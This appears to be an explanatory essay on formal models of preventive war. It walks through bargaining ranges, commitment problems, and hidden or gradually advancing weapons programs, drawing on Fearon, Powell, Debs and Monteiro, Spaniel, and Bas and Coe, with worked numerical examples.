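# Preventive war against rival programs whose progress cannot be observed

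## What is a preventive war, and why would a rival's future strength cause one?

A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It can range from a single air strike on a reactor to a full invasion. The attacker expects to lose relative power if it waits, so it prefers to fight while its odds are still good. Historians have found this reasoning behind wars across nearly three thousand years. Since the 1990s, political scientists have also studied it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The problem is harder when the rival's program is secret. The fearful state must then act on intelligence that may be missing, late or wrong, and it may attack a country that is not building the feared weapon, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

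In this literature, the declining state is the one that stands to lose relative power and must decide whether to strike. The target is the state it suspects of building new capability.

Levy's *Preventive War* defines the term as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states, and sums up its logic as "better now than later". Levy distinguishes this from a preemptive attack, in which a state believes its rival is about to attack and wants the advantage of striking first. A government that learns enemy crews are fueling their bombers tonight and hits the airfield first acts preemptively, while one that bombs a reactor because it might yield a weapon in five years acts preventively. On Levy's account, preemptors do not want war but think they have no choice, while preventers want a war now to avoid the risk of one on worse terms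 later.

Levy defines preventive war narrowly. He excludes alliances, rearmament and covert action, which are other ways a state can respond to its decline. Other scholars would include force used to protect a state's prestige or a threatened international order. Levy thinks such a broad definition makes it harder to tell what caused what.

### The bargaining range

Fear of a stronger rival does not explain a war by itself, because war harms both sides and both know this beforehand. The central puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is why the two states do not agree in advance on roughly what the war would have decided, and so avoid the losses.

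Fearon's model has two states dividing a pie of size 1, which could be territory or influence over a region. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pie and each side bears a cost. Suppose the declining state would win with probability 0.7 and each side's cost is 0.1. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the declining state and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the target. These values add up to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is the value that fighting destroys, which is the cost of preventive war, C. Both states do better than they would by fighting under any peaceful split that gives the declining state more than 0.6 and the target more than 0.2. The declining state's share can therefore be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range.

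The result assumes that the two states accept that there is one true probability of victory, that they do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a better deal than war exists even when the prize, such as a throne or a holy site, cannot be divided. The states could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the destruction. They do not do this because the loser could refuse to hand over the prize, and nobody could force it to.

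### The commitment problem

Now suppose the dispute runs for two periods, with a pie of 1 in each, and both states value the two periods equally. The winner of a war in the first period takes both pies, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in each period. Attacking now therefore gives the declining state 0.6 in each period, or 1.2 in total.

In the first period of peace, the target can give the declining state at most the whole pie, worth 1. In the second period the target is stronger and will not accept less than it could get by fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.3, the target's rises to 0.7. War is then worth 0.6 to the target, so it will leave the declining state at most 0.4. Peace can be worth up to 1.4 to the declining state over the two periods, so it has no reason to attack. If its chance of winning falls to 0.05 instead, war is worth 0.85 to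 the target, which will leave the declining state at most 0.15. Peace is then worth at most 1.15, and the declining state attacks.

| Declining state's chance of winning in period 2 | Most it can keep in period 2 | Most that peace can give over both periods | Value of attacking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 1.2 |

The war in the last row leaves both states worse off than a deal would. A split of 0.7 to 0.3 in each period would give the declining state 1.4 and the target 0.6, compared with 1.2 and 0.4 from war. The target would accept this deal today. But once it has grown strong it can demand 0.85 of the second pie, and no court or police force can make it keep the agreement. Powell, like Fearon, calls this a commitment problem, because a state cannot bind itself today not to exploit an advantage it will have tomorrow.

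How large a shift it takes depends on how one counts. In the two-period example the chance of winning has to drop from 0.7 to below 0.1, which is an enormous fall. It has to be that large because the target can offer the whole first pie as compensation, and the first pie is half of everything in dispute. Powell also works through a version with endless periods, in which fighting permanently destroys a fraction C of the pie. There one generous period counts for little, and if the states are patient the declining state attacks whenever

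D × (1 − C) > C,

where D is the fall in its probability of winning. With C = 0.2, a fall of more than 0.25 is enough.

War comes even more easily in Fearon's own version, which counts the cost of war only once and lets the rising state make all the demands. If each state values the next period at 90 percent of the present one and war costs the declining state 0.1, a fall in its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.66 is enough to make attack rational. Powell, discussing a related model of Fearon's, objects that a one-time cost becomes negligible relative to an endless stream of benefits. If the damage lasts, only large and rapid shifts in power lead to war. Lasting damage seems the more natural assumption for a war that wrecks cities and industry, though perhaps less so for a single air strike.

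Contrary to the usual story, the declining state in Fearon's model attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later attack. He illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that needed its oil. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, instead counts the probability of a future war among the things that strengthen the preventive motive. In Fearon's model, the motive exists even when everyone expects no later war. It also requires no suspicion about the target's character. Both states understand each other's aims perfectly, and the target will press its advantage simply because it can.

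Preemption is a related problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight it out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With war costs of 0.1 on each side, no peaceful split is safe once striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 0.2. Powell points out that a state that holds its fire gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so shifts power toward the rival. Preemption differs from prevention in its timing, since the advantage can pass to the other side within hours.

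Scholars disagree about how many wars this explains. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy can think of no case in which the preventive motive alone was sufficient to cause a war. He notes that declining states often do nothing, as when Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and when the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. Fearon's reading of 1914 is close to Levy's view. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which made them readier to risk a general war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The commitment problem is best understood as a pressure toward war that other causes may add to and heavy expected losses may outweigh.

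### Growth and choice

In the example above, the declining state's chance of winning falls without either state choosing it. This is a fair picture of power shifts that come from population and economic growth. But a state can also choose to shift power, for instance by starting a weapons program. Political scientists call the first kind of shift exogenous and the second endogenous.

When a power shift is endogenous, the theory must explain why a target that knows its program will provoke an attack does not drop the program. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that states do sometimes limit their own future strength, by accepting demilitarized zones or abandoning armament programs. In his model, where both sides have complete information, shifts in power never lead to war as long as the states can negotiate over the things that determine their power. Fearon had already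 recognized that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of the sources of its new strength. He reads the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals gains of their own, as a way of doing so.

Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives two examples that show why the distinction matters. In the 1980s the Japanese and West German economies grew quickly relative to the American one, but neither country built a powerful military or a nuclear arsenal, and the United States never treated either as a security threat. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have made it safe from an American invasion for the first time.

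Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, the political scientists whose work Kocher was explaining, argue that power shifts large and rapid enough to create a serious danger of war almost always come from a government's decision to build new military capabilities quickly, rather than from uneven economic growth. If they are right, a theory of preventive war has to explain why a government would choose such a shift in some cases and not in others.

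Still, governments sometimes fear a rival's growth. Levy notes that in 1941 Japan's leaders worried most about their shortage of resources and their inability to keep up with American economic power. He also warns that standard statistics on armies, spending and industry miss some of the shifts that have most frightened states, such as Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and the Iraqi nuclear program, both of which resulted from decisions.

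### Hidden action, signals and guesses

Chadefaux's way of avoiding war requires each side to know what the other is doing. That condition fails when a program is secret.

The first is hidden action, a choice the other side cannot directly see. An employer who sees only monthly sales figures cannot tell whether a salesman worked hard or got lucky. Similarly, a declining state may be unable to see whether the target has started a weapons program. It has to rely on signals, which are pieces of intelligence such as a satellite photograph of trucks outside an unmarked building. A signal can be missing, late or wrong.

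Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief after seeing a signal. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a country has a secret program. They then intercept a kind of message that turns up in 80 percent of countries with a program and 10 percent of countries without one. Out of 100 such countries, 20 have a program, and 16 of those produce the message. Of the 80 without a program, 8 also produce it. So 16 of the 24 countries with the message have a program, and the analysts should raise their estimate from 20 percent to about 67 percent.

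The absence of the message is also evidence, and in this example it lowers the estimate from 20 percent to about 5. The drop is this large only because the message is hard to suppress. If the target hides its work so well that the message appears in just 30 percent of real programs, its absence lowers the estimate only to about 16 percent. The better a state conceals its programs, the less reassurance others can draw from finding nothing, and this hurts an innocent state with a reputation for concealment as much as a guilty one.

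The calculation took the 20 percent as given, but the target decides whether to start a program, and its decision depends on how likely it thinks a strike is. This kind of decision can be modeled with a mixed strategy, a plan under which a player chooses each of several actions with a definite probability. Ticket inspection on a railway is an everyday example. If inspectors rode every train, nobody would dodge the fare and the inspections would waste money, but if they never rode, everyone would dodge. In the stable outcome, inspectors ride some trains at random and a certain share of passengers risk not paying.

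A declining state would have no reason to strike a target that never built weapons, but if it never struck without proof, the target would be tempted to build in secret. In Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war, which combines hidden action and mixed strategies, the declining state sometimes attacks a target that has built nothing.

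## Why can a hidden weapons program cause a war that a visible one would not?

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) keep Chadefaux's idea that a state chooses whether to become stronger, but hide that choice from the declining state. They find that a program can cause a war if the declining state might miss it, but never if the declining state is sure to see it, however large a shift in power it would bring.

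### The game

The model has two periods, with a pie of 1 to divide in each. The first period runs in four steps.

1. The target decides whether to start a weapons program. Starting one costs it k, and the weapon is ready only in the second period.
2. The declining state receives a signal. If there is a program, it finds out with probability p, the detection probability. If there is no program, it hears nothing.
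3. The declining state either attacks or offers the target a share of the pie.
4. The target accepts the offer or fights.

In the second period the target has the weapon if it started a program and the declining state did not attack. The declining state then makes another offer. A preventive war always stops the program.

The signal can miss a program but never gives a false positive, so a positive report proves that a program exists. No report could mean either that the target has built nothing or that the spies have failed to detect what it built.

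This model can use the figures from the earlier examples. War is worth 0.6 to the declining state and 0.2 to an unarmed target, so the cost of preventive war, C, is 0.2. Suppose the program costs k = 0.05 and the weapon would raise the target's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7, and its value of war from 0.2 to 0.6. If both states value the two periods equally, the effect of militarization, E, is a gain of 0.4 in the target's bargaining power.

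Because the declining state makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, it never gives the target more than the target could get by fighting. That is 0.2 for an unarmed target and 0.6 for an armed one. Over both periods the payoffs are:

| | Declining state attacks | Declining state holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Target starts a program | declining state 1.4, target 0.35 | declining state 1.2, target 0.75 |
| Target does not | declining state 1.4, target 0.4 | declining state 1.6, target 0.4 |

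If the declining state attacks, it gets 0.6 now and 0.8 later, when the target is still weak. If it does not attack and the program is real, it gets 0.8 now and 0.4 later.

A target without a program gets 0.4 whether or not the declining state attacks it, because the peaceful offer leaves it no better off than a war would. The declining state therefore bears the whole waste of a preventive war. This drastically simplifies the position of a country facing invasion.

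The previous section's two-period example had the same fall in the declining state's chance of winning, from 0.7 to 0.3, but no war. The fall leads to war here because the declining state pays for the war only once and the target cannot make offers to prevent it.

### Why visibility brings peace

Suppose p = 1, so that the declining state sees every program. If the target starts one, the declining state attacks, since 1.4 is more than 1.2, and the target ends with 0.35 instead of 0.4. Knowing this, the target does not start one. The declining state sees that there is no program and makes a peaceful offer.

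Smaller shifts also end in peace, but because the declining state does better by tolerating the program than by attacking. If the weapon would raise the target's chance of winning only from 0.3 to 0.4, E is 0.1. Tolerating the program gives the declining state 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, while attacking gives it 1.4. The target therefore arms openly, gaining 0.1 at a cost of 0.05. If E is below k, the weapon is worth less to the target than it costs, so the target has no reason to build it.

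When the target chooses whether to arm and the declining state can observe that choice, the only shifts in power that occur are too small to fight over. Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, an exchange with the political scientist David Lake, that a state that can perfectly detect an attempt to arm can always deter it with a credible threat of preventive war. The threat works only because there is a delay between investing in a weapon and having it. If the target got the weapon as soon as it invested, the declining state would have nothing left to prevent.

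### Why the hidden case has no simple solution

Now suppose that p is less than 1 and that the declining state attacks only when it has proof. A target that starts a program then gets the weapon whenever the intelligence fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain is (1 − p)E. If that is no more than k, starting a program is not worthwhile, so the target stays unarmed and peace holds, as it does under full visibility.

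With p = 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and costs 0.05, so the target will want to take it. It hopes to present the declining state with a *fait accompli*, a weapon finished before anyone could prevent it. But if the target were certain to arm, the declining state would attack even after silence, and the target would be spending 0.05 on a program that never survives. It would do better to stop. If it stopped for good, however, the declining state would have no reason to attack after silence, so the target would want to start again.

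No pair of definite plans is stable here, so Debs and Monteiro look for a mixed strategy, in which each state chooses each action with some probability. A state will randomize only if it expects the same payoff from either action. This condition gives one equation for each state, and solving the two equations gives the probabilities.

Start with the target. Call r the probability that the declining state holds back after silence. A program succeeds only if the intelligence misses it and the declining state then holds back, which happens with probability (1 − p)r. The target is indifferent when the expected gain equals the cost:

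(1 − p) × r × E = k, so r = k / ((1 − p)E).

With p = 0.5 this gives 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, so the declining state holds back after silence a quarter of the time and attacks otherwise.

Now take the declining state. Call q the probability that the target starts a program. After silence, Bayes' rule puts the chance that a program exists at q(1 − p)/(1 − qp), which is the chance of a program that the intelligence missed, divided by the chance of silence for any reason. If there is a program, holding back costs the declining state E. Attacking costs it C either way. It is indifferent when

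E × q(1 − p)/(1 − qp) = C, so q = 1 / (p + (1 − p)E/C).

In the example, E is twice C, so the declining state is indifferent when it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the target has a program. With p = 0.5, the declining state holds that belief if the target arms with probability 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

Across 300 such confrontations, the target starts a program in 200, and the declining state detects 100 of these programs and attacks them all. In the other 200 confrontations it detects nothing. It cannot tell the 100 targets with hidden programs from the 100 with none, so it attacks three quarters of each group. War occurs in 250 confrontations, a probability of 0.83, and 75 of these wars, or 30 percent, are mistaken preventive wars against targets with no program. Twenty-five hidden programs succeed, and 25 targets without programs avoid attack.

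William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, simplifies the game so that each state makes one choice without seeing the other's. He also finds that both states must randomize, so every outcome happens some of the time, including an attack on a state that is building nothing. The declining state's payoff is exactly what it would get from war, which in the example is 1.4, compared with 1.6 under full visibility.

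The target does not benefit from secrecy. Since it is indifferent between arming and not arming, its average payoff is 0.4, the same as when the declining state can see everything. The target's ability to hide lowers the declining state's payoff by 0.2. In this model, the target would gain nothing from agreeing to transparency unless the declining state shared its gain.

### What better detection changes

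Combining the two probabilities gives the probability of war, 1 − k/(pC + (1 − p)E). As p rises, the example changes as follows.

| Detection probability (p) | Target arms (q) | Holds back after silence (r) | Probability of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 8% |
| 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.78 | under 1% |
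| 0.875 and above | 0 | 1 | 0 | no wars |

Debs and Monteiro prove in the article's online appendix that better information always shrinks the set of conditions under which war can happen, makes war less likely within that set, and reduces the share of wars that are mistaken.

The table also shows the target arming more often as detection improves. The better the declining state's spies are, the more reassured it is when they find nothing. It remains in doubt only if enough programs still go undetected, and when spies catch most programs, that requires the target to start them more often. As a result, the chance that the target ends up with the weapon also rises, from about 8 percent at p = 0.5 to about 10 percent at p = 0.8.

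Inside the war zone, better intelligence mostly changes who gets attacked. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, an innocent target's chance of being attacked falls from 75 percent to 37.5 percent. The overall risk of war hardly changes, because the declining state attacks fewer innocent targets but more programs it has caught.

The risk of war drops from about 78 percent to zero when the probability of detection, p, reaches 0.875. Just below that point, the declining state almost never attacks without proof, and one program in eight goes undetected. The target's expected gain from arming is therefore about one eighth of 0.4, or 0.05, which equals the cost of the program. If detection is any better, the expected gain is less than the cost, so the target does not arm and the declining state has no program to attack.

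The threshold is 1 − k/E, so it rises as the program gets cheaper. If k were 0.1, a detection probability of 0.75 would be enough for peace. If k were 0.01, the declining state would need to detect 97.5 percent of programs. A government that improves its intelligence from poor to good may therefore reduce the danger of war only a little, while a government close to the threshold may remove the danger with a small improvement. Neither government could tell which position it was in without knowing what the program cost its rival and what the weapon was worth to that rival.

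The drop is probably this sharp only because the model has a single target, whose costs everyone knows. If there were many possible targets whose programs differed in cost, each would have its own threshold, and the average risk of war would fall more gradually.

### How literally to take the dice

No government randomly chooses war with a 75 percent probability, and the model would be a poor guide if it required that.

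Game theorists often read a mixed strategy as a description of uncertainty. The declining state may have definite reasons for attacking or waiting, such as the president's mood or a general's private estimate of casualties, but the target cannot observe them and can only assign a probability to an attack. Foreign analysts face the same uncertainty about the target's decision. On this reading, r is the probability of attack that a well-informed target would expect, and nobody needs to randomize on purpose.

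In their reply to Lake, Debs and Monteiro claim only that their theory shows which conditions make a preventive war more likely, and against which sort of state. They write that theories rarely predict specific events, and they do not claim that theirs retrospectively predicts the invasion of Iraq.

This is a fair answer to someone who objects to the 83 percent, but a less complete one to someone who doubts how the probabilities move, because those movements also come from the indifference conditions. In the model, the declining state's chance of holding back after silence depends on k and E, the target's stakes, and not on C, its own cost of war. If that cost doubled but war remained worth fighting, the declining state would attack silent targets just as often, and the target would respond by arming more. A real cabinet that learned that a war would cost twice as much would surely be more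 reluctant to start one.

The claims that visible programs do not cause wars, and that peace is not stable when a program is cheap, detection is poor and the shift in power is large, do not depend on either side randomizing its choices. The finding that better detection leads the target to arm more often holds only if each side correctly anticipates how likely the other is to arm or attack, which is hard for two governments to do in a single crisis.

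Lake objects that Debs and Monteiro turn a commitment problem into a problem of asymmetric information, in which one side knows something the other does not. They reply that the war happens because a state cannot commit not to arm in secret. Both descriptions fit the game, because war happens only if the target cannot bind itself not to build and the declining state cannot see everything the target does. Better inspection can therefore substitute for trust in this model, at least above the threshold.

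### When a strike only buys time

In the two-period game, a preventive war permanently keeps the target from arming, because there is no third period in which it could try again. Debs and Monteiro's appendix extends the game to an infinite horizon. The first period repeats for as long as the target stays unarmed and at peace, and a target that gets the weapon keeps it permanently. A preventive war prevents the target from starting a program for N periods, after which it can try again. Debs and Monteiro call N the effectiveness of the war.

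The weapon now benefits its owner in every later period, while the program and the war each cause a one-time loss. To compare them, the one-time losses have to be spread over time. If each state values the next period at 90 percent of the present one, a single loss of 0.05 is equivalent to losing 0.005 in every period forever. Secret arming is therefore much harder to deter. With E measured as the discounted gain per period, the weapon from the main example is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Secret arming is unattractive only if (1 − p) × 0.36 is at most 0.005, so the declining state would have to catch about 98.6 percent of programs, compared with 87.5 percent in the two-period game.

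The cost of war also depends on N. A declining state that wants to keep the target disarmed by force must strike again each time the target regains its chance, once every N + 1 periods. Write δ for the value of the next period relative to this one. The cost of repeated striking, spread evenly, is then

C × (1 − δ)/(1 − δᴺ⁺¹) per period.

With C = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, this is 0.105 if a strike buys one period and 0.029 if it buys ten.

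The role of N is easier to see with a weaker weapon. If the weapon would raise the target's chance of winning only from 0.3 to 0.4, then E = 0.09. With p = 0.5 and k = 0.05 as before, the formulas in the appendix give these results.

| Periods a strike buys (N) | What happens | Probability of war in a period when the target can arm | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target arms and the declining state tolerates it | 0 | no wars |
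| 2 to 4 | Declining state pays the target not to arm | 0 | no wars |
| 5 | War possible | 0.897 | 84% |
| 10 | War possible | 0.894 | 91% |

If a strike delays the rival's program by only one period, it is not worth making, even against a program the declining state has seen. As strikes become more effective, the declining state becomes able to use them, and war becomes possible once they delay the program by five periods or more. The general result, given in the appendix, is that a more effective strike widens the conditions under which war can happen.

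Yet within those conditions, a longer respite makes war slightly less likely but a larger share of wars mistaken. When a strike would delay the program for longer, it is worth making on weaker suspicion. The target anticipates this and arms less often, about 15 percent of the time when N = 5 and 9 percent when N = 10. But when the declining state sees no sign of a program, it attacks just as often as before, because that probability depends only on the target's stakes. Since fewer targets are arming, a larger share of these attacks hit states that have no program.

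Lowering the cost of war, C, has the same effect in the two-period game. If C falls from 0.2 to 0.1 at p = 0.5, the target arms 40 percent of the time instead of 67, and the probability of war falls from 0.83 to 0.80. The share of wars fought against targets that had not armed rises from 30 to 56 percent. A government with precise bombs and a distant, weak enemy would therefore go to war slightly less often than one with a harder enemy, but would attack countries that had not armed much more often.

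Lake describes the model as showing that cheaper and more effective wars make preventive war more likely. Debs and Monteiro also say, in their general account, that war becomes more likely as its cost falls relative to the shift in power. This is right about whether the states enter the range of conditions in which war can occur. Within that range, a larger shift in power makes war more likely, but a lower cost of war does not.

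### Can the declining state pay the target not to build?

The middle row of the table contains a peaceful alternative that the two-period game lacks. The declining state can offer the target a bigger share in every period as long as no sign of a program appears. If it sees a program, it attacks. If either side breaks the arrangement, both return to dangerous guessing.

The target will accept only a concession that it prefers to the gamble. In the example, it needs a share of about 0.242 in each period instead of 0.2. The declining state will offer this only if it does better by conceding than by playing the guessing game. If a strike would delay the program by three periods, the declining state will offer up to about 0.252, so a deal is possible. If the delay would be five periods, it will offer no more than 0.238, which is too little. A more effective strike can therefore prevent a settlement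 that both sides would have accepted if the strike were less effective.

Making the states more patient can make a deal harder to reach. In many repeated games patience helps cooperation, because players who care about the future do not want to ruin it for a quick gain. Here, though, arming is an investment in the future. A more patient target gives the one-time cost k less weight relative to the permanent gain, so it demands a larger concession. The declining state, meanwhile, finds the one-time destruction of a war easier to bear. In the limit of perfect patience, a deal is possible only if (1 − p) times the weapon's gain per period is no more than C/(N + 1). In the example, this requires 0.05 to be no more than 0.2/(N + 1). A strike that sets the program back four periods (N = 4) therefore rules out a deal between very patient states, but not between states that value the next period at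 90 percent of the current one.

Spaniel thinks Debs and Monteiro give this alternative too little attention. On his account, the declining state can usually buy the target off even if it cannot observe the program. Arming would win the target some share of what is in dispute, so offering it that share, minus what it saves by not building, removes its reason to build. The deal fails only when it would leave the declining state with less than war would, which depends mostly on the program's cost. If the program is very expensive, the target cannot credibly threaten to build and gets no concessions. If it is very cheap, the required bribe is too large, and each state is left guessing what the other will do. Between these extremes, bribes work and both states are better off than when the program is cheap.

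A target can therefore gain from having a more expensive program. In the example with N = 5, the appendix's formulas give the target an average of 0.2 per period at k = 0.05, where no deal is possible. At k = 0.09, a deal becomes possible at a share of about 0.238, and the declining state also does slightly better than it would by guessing.

Spaniel uses this to reinterpret weapons inspections. Inspectors cannot see everything, but they tend to watch the places where building is cheapest. A target that wants to cheat has to build somewhere more expensive. This raises k, the cost of building, and makes the target more credible when it promises not to build. Debs and Monteiro reply that in their framework inspections work by providing information. If inspections are informative enough, the target does not try to build because it knows it would be caught. Debs and Monteiro accept that the effect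 on cost is worth studying.

The two accounts are closer than the exchange suggests. The condition for peace without concessions is (1 − p)E ≤ k, and inspectors can help satisfy it by raising p or k. The accounts remain complementary when the declining state can offer concessions. If it detected nothing in the example, the target would demand about 0.294 per period to forgo the weapon, nearly the 0.3 it would get with it. At p = 0.5 the target would accept 0.242, so monitoring reduces the concessions needed to buy it off.

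Debs and Monteiro also argue in the exchange that a declining state's fear of missing *future* programs might be enough to cause war, even if it knew that the target had none today, but their equations imply the opposite. A declining state that was sure about the present period could collect its peaceful share, 0.8 in the example, and still strike in the next period. It would give up nothing by waiting, and it would put off the losses of war. The argument would work only if something made a later strike harder, such as an army being unable to stay deployed in the desert for another year, and their model includes nothing of this kind.

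Concessions can also fail when the credibility of a preventive strike changes over time. *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel 2015) examines a declining state that cannot credibly threaten war now but will be able to later, for example because it is recovering from another conflict. If the target accepts concessions and waits, the declining state will have no reason to continue them once it can threaten war, so the target builds weapons while it can. If preventive war were never an option, the two could reach a settlement that both preferred. This problem does not arise in Debs and Monteiro's model, where the cost of war is the same in every period.

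### What the model leaves out

In this model, a strike always works. In the two-period version it ends the program, and in the longer version it sets the target back by a fixed number of periods that both sides know in advance. In reality, a strike may miss a buried site, or destroy the buildings but leave the scientists alive. If a strike could fail, attacking would be worth less to the declining state at any given level of suspicion, and a target might arm in the hope that its program would survive.

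The model also fixes the detection probability. The target cannot lower it by digging deeper tunnels or raise it by inviting inspectors, though governments do both. Spies in the model never falsely report a program, so every mistaken war starts after they have reported nothing. This assumption fits reality poorly, because intelligence services also report programs that do not exist.

The narrowest assumption may be that the target either starts a program or does not, and that any program surviving one period yields a finished weapon in the next. There is no half-built reactor or growing stockpile, so the declining state cannot wait and watch the program's progress. It has one chance to strike each program and must act on whatever it knows then. Bas and Coe instead model a program that advances over time, which the other state observes only imperfectly and may leave alone until the weapon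 seems close.

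## How long does a state wait when it sees a rival's progress only now and then?

Building a bomb takes years, so a government watching a rival's program can usually choose to look again later. Bas and Coe (2016) build their model around that choice in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. The target's program must pass through two stages, each of random length. The declining state knows that the program exists but not how far it has progressed, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's one-shot model it is unsure whether a program exists.

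### The game

A program in stage one has not yet solved the first big problem, such as enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. In stage two it has solved that problem but still has to turn the material into a working weapon. Each period has four steps.

1. The declining state either attacks or offers the target a share of the pie. If the target rejects the offer, there is a war.
2. If there is peace, the target decides whether to work on its program. The work costs it nothing.
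3. A program in stage one reaches stage two with probability ε. A program in stage two, including one that has just arrived there, produces a weapon with probability λ.
4. With probability σ, the declining state learns which stage the program is in. Otherwise it hears nothing.

Whatever the declining state learns is true, and the target knows what the declining state has learned. Everyone notices at once when the target finishes a weapon, for example because the target tests it, and from then on the declining state has to offer the target a bigger share of the pie in every period. A war ends the game. The winner takes the whole pie permanently, but the fighting destroys a fixed share of it in every period.

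Coe's 2012 dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, contains an early version of the model he wrote with Bas. In it, he suggests that each period lasts between three months and a year, roughly the time the United States would need to digest a discovery, make a decision and mount an attack. He doubts that American intelligence would get definitive information about a program's stage more often than once every two years or less often than once every ten, which puts σ between 0.1 and 0.5.

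### Why the target keeps building

If the declining state has made no deal to reward the target for stopping work on a weapon, the target has no reason to stop. The work is free, so the target is no worse off if it fails this period, and a weapon would force the declining state to offer the target more.

Bas and Coe prove in the article's online appendix that the target still builds, even though the declining state may attack if it sees the program in stage two and would be reassured if it saw the program in stage one. The target can get the weapon only by passing through stage two, so staying in stage one only postpones its chance of getting the weapon. If the declining state catches the target in stage two, the target gets its payoff from war. It never has to accept less than that, because it could start a war itself.

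While it waits, the declining state offers the target less than the target would get by fighting. It can do this because each peaceful period gives the target another chance to get the weapon.

Since the target always builds, the declining state learns nothing from reports that it is building, only from reports of the program's stage. Both sides had to randomize their choices in the one-shot game, but neither has to in this model because the uncertainty comes from chance in engineering and spying. The declining state may randomize only when it has waited just long enough to be indifferent between attacking and waiting.

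### Is proof of progress enough to justify an attack?

Suppose the declining state learns that the program is in stage two. Let w be what war is worth to it per period, D the fall in its chance of winning if the target gets the weapon, C the share of the pie that war destroys, and δ the value of the next period relative to this one. Bas and Coe's condition for an immediate attack can be written as

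δλ/(1 − δ) × (D − C) > 1 − w.

The right side is what the declining state gives up this period by fighting, if the target would otherwise let it have the whole pie. The left side is the expected loss from waiting. The target gets the weapon with probability λ, and from then on the declining state receives D − C less per period than if it had gone to war. The factor δ/(1 − δ) is the value today of one unit in every later period.

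For example, suppose the declining state would win a war now with probability 0.9, and that war would cost it 0.05 per period and the target 0.1, so their combined cost, C, is 0.15. War is worth 0.85 to the declining state and nothing to the target, so the target will concede everything while it works on the weapon. Suppose the weapon would cut the declining state's chance of winning to 0.55, so that it would keep 0.65 of the pie once the target was armed. If both states value the next period at 90 percent of this one, the condition becomes 9λ × 0.2 > 0.15, which holds when λ is above about 0.083.

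If a stage-two program would take more than 12 periods on average to produce a weapon, the declining state would not attack it even with complete proof. It would not attack a stage-one program either, since that is further from success. The target would eventually get the weapon without being attacked.

### What silence does to the declining state's belief

If the declining state would attack on proof of stage two, it also has to decide what to do without proof. Suppose it last saw the program in stage one and has heard nothing for i periods. Let T be the sum, for every j from 1 to i, of

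(1 − ε)ⁱ⁻ʲ × ε × (1 − λ)ʲ.

The probability that the program is now in stage two is

T / ((1 − ε)ⁱ + T).

Each term of T is the probability that the program stayed in stage one for i − j periods, then advanced, and has since failed at all j of its chances to produce a weapon, including one in the period when it advanced. The term (1 − ε)ⁱ is the probability that it never advanced. The declining state can rule out every history that ends in a weapon, because it would have noticed a weapon.

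The formula does not include σ, the quality of the intelligence. The declining state is equally likely to hear nothing in either stage, so it cannot infer the stage from silence. Its belief changes because time has passed and no weapon has appeared.

One program is hard to finish. With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, it takes five periods on average to pass stage one and ten to pass stage two. After one silent period, T is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the belief is 0.18/(0.8 + 0.18), or 18 percent. A second program is hard to start. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, it takes ten periods on average to pass stage one but only a little over three to pass stage two.

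| Periods of silence | Belief that a hard-to-finish program is in stage two | Belief that a hard-to-start program is in stage two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 7% |
| 5 | 59% | 20% |
| 10 | 80% | 24% |
| Limit | 100% | 26% |

With the hard-to-finish program, the declining state eventually becomes almost certain that the target has reached stage two and got stuck there. With the hard-to-start program, the declining state never puts the chance that the target has reached stage two above 26 percent. If that program had advanced, it would probably have produced a weapon by now, so the absence of a weapon suggests that it is still in stage one.

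### How long the declining state waits

The declining state fears a weapon in the next period, and that risk depends on λ as well as on the state's belief about which stage the program has reached. With the hard-to-finish program, the risk starts at 2 percent per period and rises toward 10 percent as the silence continues. With the hard-to-start program, it starts at 3 percent and also rises toward 10 percent. A program that is probably still in stage one but would finish quickly after advancing can therefore be as dangerous as one that is almost certainly in stage two.

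The two programs differ in how likely the declining state is to get good news. If σ is 0.3, then even after a long silence about the hard-to-start program, there is still a 20 percent chance each period that the next look will show it in stage one. For the hard-to-finish program, this chance shrinks toward zero as the silence continues.

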